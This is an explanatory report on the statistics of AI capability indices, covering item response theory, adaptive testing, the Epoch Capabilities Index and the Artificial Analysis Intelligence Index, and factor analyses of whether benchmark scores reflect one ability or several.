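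Adaptive testing chooses each question using the model's answers so far. The program starts from a middling estimate of ability, gives the model the question that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate and picks the next question. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier question. The program stops when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out. Truong and colleagues tried this on HELM with Llama 3.1 8B, which was not used in the calibration. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection gave estimates closer to the full-test ability than random selection did.

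Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough trial so far in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted a separate two-parameter formula to each of six benchmarks, using 102 base models from a public leaderboard. They left out fine-tuned and merged versions because clusters of near-identical models could distort the fit. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each (copies saved partway through training), which gave 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

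They judged the methods partly by rank error, since a good estimate from one benchmark should predict a model's rank on another that tests the same ability, as with ARC Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU. They also measured how much the results varied from one checkpoint to the next. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
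|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| IRT ability from random questions | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| IRT ability from adaptive questions | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

IRT scoring accounts for most of the improvement in rank error. With 500 questions, it did not reduce the fluctuation in results, while adaptive selection cut it by more than half. Even 50 adaptively selected questions predicted ranks slightly better than accuracy on the full benchmarks, with an error of 8.8 against 9.1. Adaptive selection helps partly by avoiding bad questions. Those with wrong answer keys tend to have a low slope, so they provide little information. Sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled ones when selected at random and 0.01 when selected adaptively.

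If none of the calibration models could answer certain questions, the fit gives all those questions the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model soon reaches them, and the test can't measure how far it has surpassed the older models. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regular refitting. This limit is a problem for risk estimates, because the newest and strongest model is usually the one that matters.

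They also estimated a single ability from all six benchmarks. Amber-6.7B, one of the test models, became less truthful during training and its TruthfulQA score fell, but its estimated general ability rose. An analyst who looked only at the general estimate would have missed the decline, because the fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that moved with the general trend and less to the rest.

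### Scores between right and wrong

A language model can supply more than a right or wrong answer. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can often read off the probability that it gives to the correct option. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response method puts such a probability, q, into the same fitting criterion as an ordinary answer:

−[q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)].

When q is 1 or 0, this is the usual penalty for a right or wrong answer, so one fit can use both kinds of data. Probabilities are less noisy than right-or-wrong answers. In simulations that started with right-or-wrong answers from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 models improved the question estimates slightly more than adding right-or-wrong answers from another 100. But when the researchers added right-or-wrong answers to a sample of precise probabilities, the question estimates at first got worse, because the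 method gave both kinds of data equal weight.

Takayama and Shimizu applied the method to MMLU, using probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking of open models) and right-or-wrong answers from HELM. Together the sources covered 6,544 model entries, but only 22 appeared in both. For those 22, the HELM answers tended to give higher abilities, so putting two sources on one scale does not by itself make their abilities comparable. Much of the gap seems to come from how the answers were scored. If a model assigns a probability of 40% to the correct option and 20% to each of the other three, it scores 0.4 by probability but 1 by its top choice. When the researchers scored the leaderboard data by top choice, the averages came much closer to HELM's.

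The slopes varied widely between subjects. In government and politics, the average slope was 1.93, and 5 of 193 questions had a slope of zero. In high school mathematics, the average was 0.16, and 121 of 270 questions had a slope of zero. For those 121 questions, a model's fitted ability did not help predict whether it would answer correctly.

Probabilities also reduce the number of questions needed to link ability to training compute. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) applied a related formula to 6,612 checkpoints of small models (up to 1 billion parameters) and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They calibrated the questions on models trained on five data mixtures, then estimated the abilities of models trained on 20 other mixtures from only 50 questions per benchmark. Ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, much as PC1 did within model families.

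The practical test was to predict from smaller models which of two data mixtures would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. The IRT method matched the best conventional method on three benchmarks, beat all the alternatives on four, and failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues say the questions in those last three were too alike to measure ability well. On BoolQ the standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19, against 0.55 on ARC Challenge. However, Hofmann and colleagues got steady results on HellaSwag with larger and more varied models. The range of models and the scoring method probably matter too.

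Abilities estimated from easy questions also predicted performance on hard ones. Ability measured on ARC Easy correlated at 0.99 with ability measured on ARC Challenge, and it predicted how scores on the harder set would rise with compute. Both sets test school science, so this is better evidence for prediction within a subject than for prediction of new kinds of skill. The method also needs question difficulties calibrated on earlier models, so it can't be used on a new benchmark that lacks them.

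If a model has probability p of solving a task in one try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Across a set of tasks, the share solved within k tries depends on how p varies between tasks as well as on its average. If p is 1% on every task, the model solves 63% of them within 100 tries. If p is 0 on half the tasks and 2% on the other half, the average is still 1%, but the model solves only 43%. In a smaller experiment with 12 models and 120 questions, estimating p for each question through IRT gave more accurate curves of success against number of tries than using the raw success rates from the same limited tries. The same reasoning applies to a risk parameter for an attacker who can keep trying.

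### When models are good at different things

All the formulas so far imply that if one model has a higher ability than another, it has a better chance on every question. The multidimensional version drops this restriction by giving each model several abilities and each question a slope on each of them:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Kθ_K + d).

The intercept d makes the question easier or harder for every model. If θ₁ is skill in mathematics and θ₂ is knowledge of history, a question with a large a₁ and a small a₂ favours models that are stronger in mathematics. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hofmann and colleagues tried two to five abilities within single benchmarks and found that adding abilities did not consistently improve the fit.

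The latent space item response model (LSIRM) takes a different route. It places models and questions on a map and subtracts the distance between them from the Rasch logit:

logit(P) = θ − b − distance(model, question).

A latent space item response model (LSIRM) places AI models and questions on a map, where a model does better than its general ability suggests on questions close to it and worse on distant ones. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted such a map to 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. Questions with the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", often clustered together.

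The records for one task show how extreme this could be. Of its 250 questions, the correct answer was "Yes" for 122 and "No" for 128. BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Both scored about 50%, but neither score measures reasoning.

Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost from such tendencies. A small Phi model and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differed by only 14 right answers in total, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right. When the researchers removed the estimated effect of the answer categories from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

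The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one. In a separate evaluation of 17 models, a similar adjustment for answer labels lowered, from 0.98 to 0.88, the ranking's correlation with one based on the full text of the answers. Which ranking to prefer depends on how people will use the models, so it can't be decided from the answer records alone.

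## How are the Epoch Capabilities Index and similar indices calculated?

Fitting item response theory to single questions requires a record of every answer, but developers usually publish only one total score per benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore applies the two-parameter formula, σ(α(C − D)), to whole benchmarks, where C is a model's capability and D and α are a benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with funding from Google DeepMind. They assumed that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, unless the benchmark is so easy or so hard that the score stays near 100% or 0%. The sigmoid function, σ, has this shape, with smooth bends instead of corners.

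A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks differ in difficulty. The slope is steep when the tasks are about equally hard, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short stretch of the scale. The score climbs more slowly when the tasks range from trivial to research level. Benchmarks also differ in overall difficulty, so a model with a given index value can score very differently on two of them. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini has an index value of 142 and scores of 78% on the OTIS Mock AIME competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath.

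Anyone can collect total scores from published reports. But two models that solve different halves of a benchmark get the same score, and questions with wrong answer keys still count. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model scores only about 95%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, that score converts to a capability only 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) rebuilt the index independently in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* and suggests giving each benchmark its own score ceiling to fix this.

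### Linking tests that no model shares

The formula can compare models that took different tests, provided that other models connect those tests. In this invented example, every benchmark has a slope of 0.2:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Middle benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 88% | 12% | – |
| Newer model | – | 88% | 50% |

Dividing the logit of a score by the slope gives the distance between the model and the benchmark. The older model's logits are 2 and −2, so it is 10 points above the easy benchmark and 10 below the middle one. The middle benchmark is therefore 20 points harder than the easy one. The newer model is 10 points above the middle benchmark and level with the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 10 points harder than the middle one and 30 points harder than the easy one. No model was tested on both the easy and the hard benchmark, but an analyst can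 now compare a model tested only on the easy one with a model tested only on the hard one.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, and estimating them requires several models per benchmark. Errors also carry along the chain. If the middle benchmark is the only link and the fit places it three points too high relative to the easy one, every comparison that crosses the link is off by three points. More shared models and more benchmarks in the middle reduce this error.

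This is why the index includes old benchmarks that current models have saturated. They provide almost no information about the newest models, but they connect the early models to the rest. Epoch AI added a set of them using scores from developers' reports. The links are weakest for the earliest models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

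Developers may report only their models' best results, which would inflate those models' index values. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own evaluations and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. Neither step helps if a developer has trained a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leading closed models than they are.

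### The first version: least squares

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered just under 20% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used the same set-up for every model. Others came from outside sources, where the software around the model often varied. The researchers estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, so they had about five scores per unknown.

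The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for large values. Adding this penalty, a technique called regularisation, keeps the estimates for perfect scores finite, as a prior does, but it also pulls extreme estimates slightly inwards. The fit takes a few seconds.

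As with single questions, the scores alone don't determine the scale's origin or unit. Ho and colleagues fixed the origin by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0, and fixed the unit by setting its slope to 1. WinoGrande is an older test of common-sense reasoning.

On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 (high) had 2.65. The ECI stretches the scale so that these two models sit at 130 and 150:

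ECI ≈ 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

The original GPT-4's 1.60 converts to 125. Epoch AI's table lists it at 126, a small difference that is unsurprising because the published index uses later data.

One number per model reproduced the scores better for benchmarks with more data. The average R-squared was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Some of the prediction errors varied by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test. On GeoBench, which tests more than text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

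Difficulty estimates are also less reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the sigmoid, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the expected score. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for such benchmarks are probably too high. These benchmarks also matter most for separating the strongest models.

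To find the error bar for a model, the researchers moved its capability away from the best estimate until the fit's total error had risen by 5%. The bars showed which estimates the data constrained only loosely, but they were hard to interpret because the 5% threshold was arbitrary and a bar didn't give the probability that the true value lay inside it.

### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method in 2026 to address this weakness. Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was made to provide better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, a range of values that the analyst considers possible before seeing the data. It then uses the data to work out how plausible each value is, which gives each model a probability distribution instead of a single best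 number.

The formula for the expected score stayed the same. The new part is a description of how actual scores scatter around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level. If σ_b is 0.1, a typical score misses by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, by 6 when it is 90% and by 2 when it is 99%. A five-point miss is therefore ordinary in the middle of the range and surprising near the top. Least squares treated the two misses as equally bad. Separate noise levels also let the fit give less weight to benchmarks whose scores are erratic.

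The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes such scores to 0.001 or 0.999. Tim H (2026) objected to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Some sensitivity is likely because a score affects the capability estimate through its logit, which is 6.9 at 0.999 but only 4.6 at 0.99. For example, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 and a σ_b of 0.1, a perfect score considered alone fits best with a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty if it is clipped to 0.999, but 18 points above if it is clipped to 0.99. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but a strong new model may have several perfect scores.

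The priors make every capability and difficulty between −50 and 50 equally likely on the raw scale, before the conversion to ECI units. The difficulties must add up to zero and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1, so the raw scale no longer depends on WinoGrande. The fit estimates typical slopes and noise levels from all the benchmarks. It then treats a new benchmark with only a few scores as similar to the others until that benchmark's own data indicate otherwise, which makes the estimate more stable but may hide something unusual about the benchmark.

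Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date, developer or training compute, so any rising trend over time comes from the benchmark scores rather than from such an assumption. The drawback is that when a new model has few scores, its estimate can't draw on how capable its predecessors were. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab made the opposite choice in a more complicated version of the index, assuming that each release in a family probably improves on the one before. This helped the fit converge, but it means the results are not independent evidence that new releases improve.

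The fit produces thousands of draws, each a complete set of plausible capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels. In every draw, the program adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch AI publishes the average of each AI model's values across the draws, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Given the statistical model's assumptions, the true value has a 90% chance of lying in that interval.

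The index fixes the scores of both anchor models, so those scores have no uncertainty. Uncertainty about the distance between the anchors instead widens the other models' intervals, and the effect grows with distance from the anchors. A model at 174 is 44 points above the lower anchor, more than twice the gap between the two anchors. If the fit overstated that gap by 5%, the model's true distance from the lower anchor would be about two points larger than published.

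A model now needs at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90% to get an index value, although the fit then uses all its scores. Previously, scores on any four benchmarks were enough, even if they were near 0% or 100%. The stricter rule excludes models with little informative data, but it can also exclude a very strong new model that scores above 90% on most of the benchmarks it has taken, so analysts may have no index value for the model whose risks are most pressing.

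The draws can also be used to compare two models. The probability that one is more capable is the share of draws in which its value is higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities concern general capability, not the share of tasks on which Astra would win. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

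### From a benchmark score back to an index value

Epoch AI illustrates the role of the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
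| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

An evaluator with a new model has the opposite problem, because the score is known and the capability is not. Solving the formula for capability gives

C = D + logit(p) / α,

where p is the score. For a score of 60%, the logit is 0.405. On WeirdML this implies an index value of 145.4 + 0.405/0.08, or 150.5. On ARC-AGI it implies 145.4 + 0.405/0.21, or 147.3.

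Now let the score be wrong by five percentage points in either direction:

| Score | ECI implied by WeirdML | ECI implied by ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 147.9 | 146.4 |
| 60% | 150.5 | 147.3 |
| 65% | 153.1 | 148.3 |
| 90% | 172.9 | 155.9 |
| 95% | 182.2 | 159.4 |

At a benchmark score of around 60%, a five-point error in the score shifts the estimate by about 2.6 index points on WeirdML and 1.0 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 15 index points a year since April 2024, so these errors amount to roughly two months of progress for WeirdML and three and a half weeks for ARC-AGI. The same error shifts the estimate more near the top of the range, where the difference between 90% and 95% is 9.3 index points on WeirdML and 3.6 on ARC-AGI. A score of 100% gives no finite estimate.

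If both benchmarks were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML in a combined estimate, because the weight rises with the square of the slope. A model that scored 60% on both would get about 147.7, close to the value that ARC-AGI implies. These weights follow from the fitted slopes and noise levels, and no one at Epoch AI chooses them. An evaluator who cares more about machine-learning tasks than about puzzles would have to change the index to change the weights.

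A benchmark with a steep slope measures capability precisely only near its own difficulty. Between index values of 169 and 174, the expected score on ARC-AGI rises from 99.3% to 99.8%, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, it rises from 87% to 91%. To keep measuring new models, a set of benchmarks therefore needs some with shallow slopes or a steady supply of harder ones with steep slopes.

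### Values in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and set a new record. The earlier values below come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an Epoch AI analysis that predates that release. The later values come from Bogaart and colleagues.

| Model | ECI before Claude Fable 5.2's release | ECI on 11 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 174 |
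| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – |

At 15 points a year, Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about four months of progress. Astra's value rose by three points between the two publications. Epoch AI refits all the data together, so a model's value can shift slightly even if none of its own scores change. New benchmark results for Astra and the switch to the Bayesian method may also have contributed, and the published figures don't separate these causes. A risk estimate tied to an index value should therefore include the date of the fit.

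According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, Epoch AI publishes one value per model, using the model's highest score on each benchmark. Scores can vary a great deal with how much reasoning a model is set to do before it answers. The highest score is better suited to estimating what a determined attacker could do with a model than to estimating everyday misbehaviour, because most users may run the model at a lower setting. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, so models tested more often gain a small advantage.

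### An average with hand-set weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes a simpler approach in its Intelligence Index. It runs nine evaluations and computes a weighted average, with weights that it sets by hand. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights for version 5.0, which came out in October 2026:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
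| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office tasks) | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (automating business software) | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a command line) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing tasks) | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% |
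| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge and hallucination) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond (difficult academic questions) | 10% |

Readers can check a model's total by averaging its category scores. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, and their average matches its total of 26.0. Small differences between the average and the total can arise because AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons. A model's published rating can change later, so Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in the total. The ECI leaves out Elo-style benchmarks because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

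Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, so the conditions are consistent and no scores are missing. It can also keep test questions or answers secret, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them. Artificial Analysis (2026) says that these protected evaluations now make up 60% of the index. But testing is expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at its maximum effort setting, where it scored 58. It scored 35 at low effort, and the gap between those two scores is larger than the gap between the top model and the best open-weight model. The ECI costs less to extend because it can use other people's results, but inconsistencies in those results carry over into the index.

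Readers can inspect hand-set weights, but the ranking can depend on them. Claude Opus 5.5 led the October results with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Opus scored 46% on FrontierCode and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Astra scored 42% and 63%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the first test to the second would raise Opus's index score by 1.3 points and Astra's by 2.1, removing most of Opus's one-point lead. Data can't settle which weights are right, because the choice depends on which work people think matters.

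Two components measure how models behave as well as what they can do. Five percent of the index rewards models for not hallucinating (giving false answers with confidence), and AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task in which the model breaks a guardrail. This is useful to a buyer who wants a reliable assistant, but it creates a circularity for a risk analyst. A model that breaks fewer rules gets a higher score, so part of any correlation between the index and good behaviour would come from how the index is built.

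Totals from different versions aren't comparable either. Version 5 dropped three evaluations, added two and upgraded three others. The best model led the best open-weight model by 3 points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5. An analyst who didn't know the tests had changed might conclude that open-weight models had suddenly fallen further behind.

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale. This lets it replace outdated tests in the Intelligence Index without preserving a long-term trend there. A continuous scale can't just average the current tests, because scores drop whenever harder tests replace easier ones. It has to link old tests to new ones, either through models scored on both, as the ECI does, or by running older models on the new tests. The second method gives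 stronger links but works only while the older models remain available.

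## Do benchmark scores reflect one ability or several?

The ECI's formula assigns each model a single capability value, so fitting it doesn't test whether two or three values would describe the scores better. To test that, researchers use methods that estimate the number of factors in a matrix of benchmark scores. Their estimates for language models range from one to five, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method and benchmarks. Even if they agreed on the number, researchers would still need to determine what the factors are.

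### Factor analysis and PCA

PCA summarises the scores, while factor analysis starts from an assumption about how they arise. With one factor, the assumption is

z = l · f + e,

where z is a model's standardised score on a benchmark, f is the model's value on the factor and l is the benchmark's loading. The last term, e, holds everything peculiar to that benchmark, such as random error, an odd answer format or a skill that no other benchmark needs. The method assumes that these leftovers are unrelated across benchmarks. Two benchmarks can then correlate only through the factor, and their correlation should equal the product of their loadings.

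In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns points out that PCA amounts to a factor model with the error term e set to zero, so its components absorb the quirks of individual benchmarks. In the earlier example of three benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8, PC1 explained 87% of the variance. Factor analysis gives each benchmark a loading of √0.8, or about 0.89, and the factor explains the square of that loading, or 80% of the benchmark's variance. The other 20% is specific to individual benchmarks, and PC1 included a third of it. The gap between the two methods shrinks as more benchmarks are added.

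Once there are two or more factors, the analyst also has to choose the axes. For example, two mathematics benchmarks and two general-knowledge benchmarks might have correlations of 0.8 within each subject and 0.5 between subjects. PCA then gives a PC1 with equal weights that explains 70% of the variance, and a PC2 that contrasts the two subjects and explains 20%. The analyst can turn these axes by 45 degrees, a step called rotation, without changing how well they together reproduce the scores. One axis then lies close to mathematics and the other close to knowledge, and each explains 45%. The same data can therefore be described as one general ability that explains 70% of the variance or as two abilities that explain 45% each.

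### How many factors to keep

Rotation rearranges factors but doesn't determine how many there should be. To decide that, analysts usually compare the data with random noise. Even unrelated benchmarks correlate a little by chance in a small sample, which pushes their largest eigenvalue above 1. In parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, analysts generate many random score matrices of the same size as the real one and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the random eigenvalues of the same rank.

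Krakauer made the random matrices by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys the correlations but keeps each benchmark's spread of scores. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the largest real eigenvalue was 4.50, and only 5% of the shuffled matrices had a largest eigenvalue above 2.06. The second real eigenvalue was 0.35, below its threshold of 1.48, so Krakauer kept one factor. An older rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. For a set of nine models and six benchmarks, it would have kept a second factor with an eigenvalue of 1.49, which is below the shuffled-data threshold of 1.92.

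Parallel analysis can miss a real second factor, though. The eigenvalues of five standardised benchmarks add up to 5. If the first is 4.50, only 0.50 remains, so a second factor could not have reached the required 1.48 even if it were real. With few models and a dominant first factor, the method is almost certain to find only one factor. It tends to find more in large samples, because with thousands of models the random eigenvalues stay very near 1 and even a minor factor can pass.

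### The studies side by side

Several of the studies in the table have come up before, including *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, by Burnell and colleagues, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, by Haznitrama and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the ECI. *BenchMIRT*, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, fits multidimensional IRT to individual questions, and *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits a closely related model. *AGC-Bench*, by Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), gathers 67 datasets that test creativity and averages their scores into six domains, such as humour and storytelling.

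| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 language tasks | Factor analysis | Three correlated factors with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Factor analysis with a structure chosen in advance | General factor with 66%, plus a smaller one |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | One factor with 75% |
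| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | PCA, parallel analysis | One component with 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | PCA, parallel analysis | First component with about half, second borderline |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 reasoning tasks | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | Five factors, the first with 72% of the shared variance |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 creativity domains | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | One factor with 81.5% |
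| Ai2 | 100 | 16 benchmarks, over 34,000 questions | Multidimensional IRT | Two dimensions, reasoning and safety |
| *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* | 5,055 | 858 questions | Factor model for right and wrong answers | Three factors |

Burnell and colleagues' data also contain a strong general component, although their results seem to contradict the studies that found one factor. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56. By the formula for equal correlations, PC1 must then explain at least 58% of the variance. The researchers rotated their factors and allowed them to correlate, which divided this shared variance among comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their factor model also fitted rather badly, as they expected with so few language models. Its comparative fit index, which measures the improvement over assuming no correlations, was 0.70, and social scientists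 usually look for at least 0.90.

Ilić and Gignac started from a standard theory of human intelligence and expected the tests to fall into four groups: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. According to Kearns, they could not get an acceptable fit with that division. The model that did fit had a general factor, on which every test loaded (0.81 on average), and one further factor that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing.

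Averaging also raises the share of variance that one factor explains. Beaty and colleagues averaged about 11 datasets per domain, which partly cancels the errors and peculiarities of single datasets. If every pair of datasets correlated at only 0.24, averages of 11 would correlate at about 0.78, and one factor would explain roughly 81% of the variance in the six domains. So their 81.5% does not mean that creativity is more unified than the abilities Ilić and Gignac tested, because their 66% came from individual tests.

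The dominant factor in the creativity tests also differed from the one that ordinary benchmarks share. A model's creativity score correlated at 0.55 with a test of abstract reasoning and at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

### What a wider battery adds

Epoch AI's first component explained a smaller share of the variance than those in the other analyses, perhaps because its benchmarks are more varied, including video, computer use and a factory-building game as well as question answering. Every benchmark still had a positive weight, and the largest weights were close together, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of the five most similar models, so the exact share depends partly on these estimates.

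In a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI avoided filling in missing scores by comparing only pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. It used rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks order models and so are unaffected by the sigmoid's curvature. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If abilities were largely separate, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

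The second component in Epoch AI's PCA was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model works as an agent or operates a computer, and negative weights to visual tests and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component may reflect what Anthropic chose to work on. For a risk analyst, it means that models from two developers can have the same general score but predictably different strengths.

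Adding a different kind of test can add a factor. Ten of the 16 benchmarks in Ai2's analysis came from a safety suite, and the fit separated safety from general reasoning without using benchmark labels. Ai2 found the same two dimensions when it repeated the analysis from scratch. The factors in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* follow the sources of the questions. One is tied to school mathematics problems, another to everyday common sense, and the last to TruthfulQA's common misconceptions. Because each source has its own question format, these factors could reflect format as well as ability.

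The independent rebuild of the ECI, which has four axes, shows how hard it is to measure several abilities using the scores that developers publish. Its builders wanted to put people and models on the same scale. One axis can't do that, because most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite. The four axes cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. Together they predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single axis did.

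But only 6% of the matrix's cells had scores, and repeated fits agreed on the axes only after the builders added their assumption about model families and another about the order of human groups. The axis for older tests is partly an artifact of model release dates, since nobody had run the benchmarks that define it most clearly on models released after mid-2024.

### Did reasoning models weaken the factor?

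Krakauer suggests that the general factor has peaked. He grouped models by period and ran a separate PCA for each period, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | PC1's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

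On this account, developers first improved their models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so all scores rose together. Developers then specialised, and models that reason at length before answering moved ahead on some tests but not others.

Four models are too few to support the last figure. Even if the benchmarks were completely unrelated, a sample of four would typically produce a correlation of about 0.58, positive or negative, between any two of them, and PC1 would explain at least half of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't run on a sample this small, and he treats the second factor in this period as a description that needs more data.

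He puts more weight on a five-benchmark version, in which PC1's share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. But each of those periods had only seven models. A correlation of 0.9 measured on seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99, so chance could produce a drop this large. The later analysis of economic benchmarks shows no collapse, with a PC1 share of 79.4% among frontier models.

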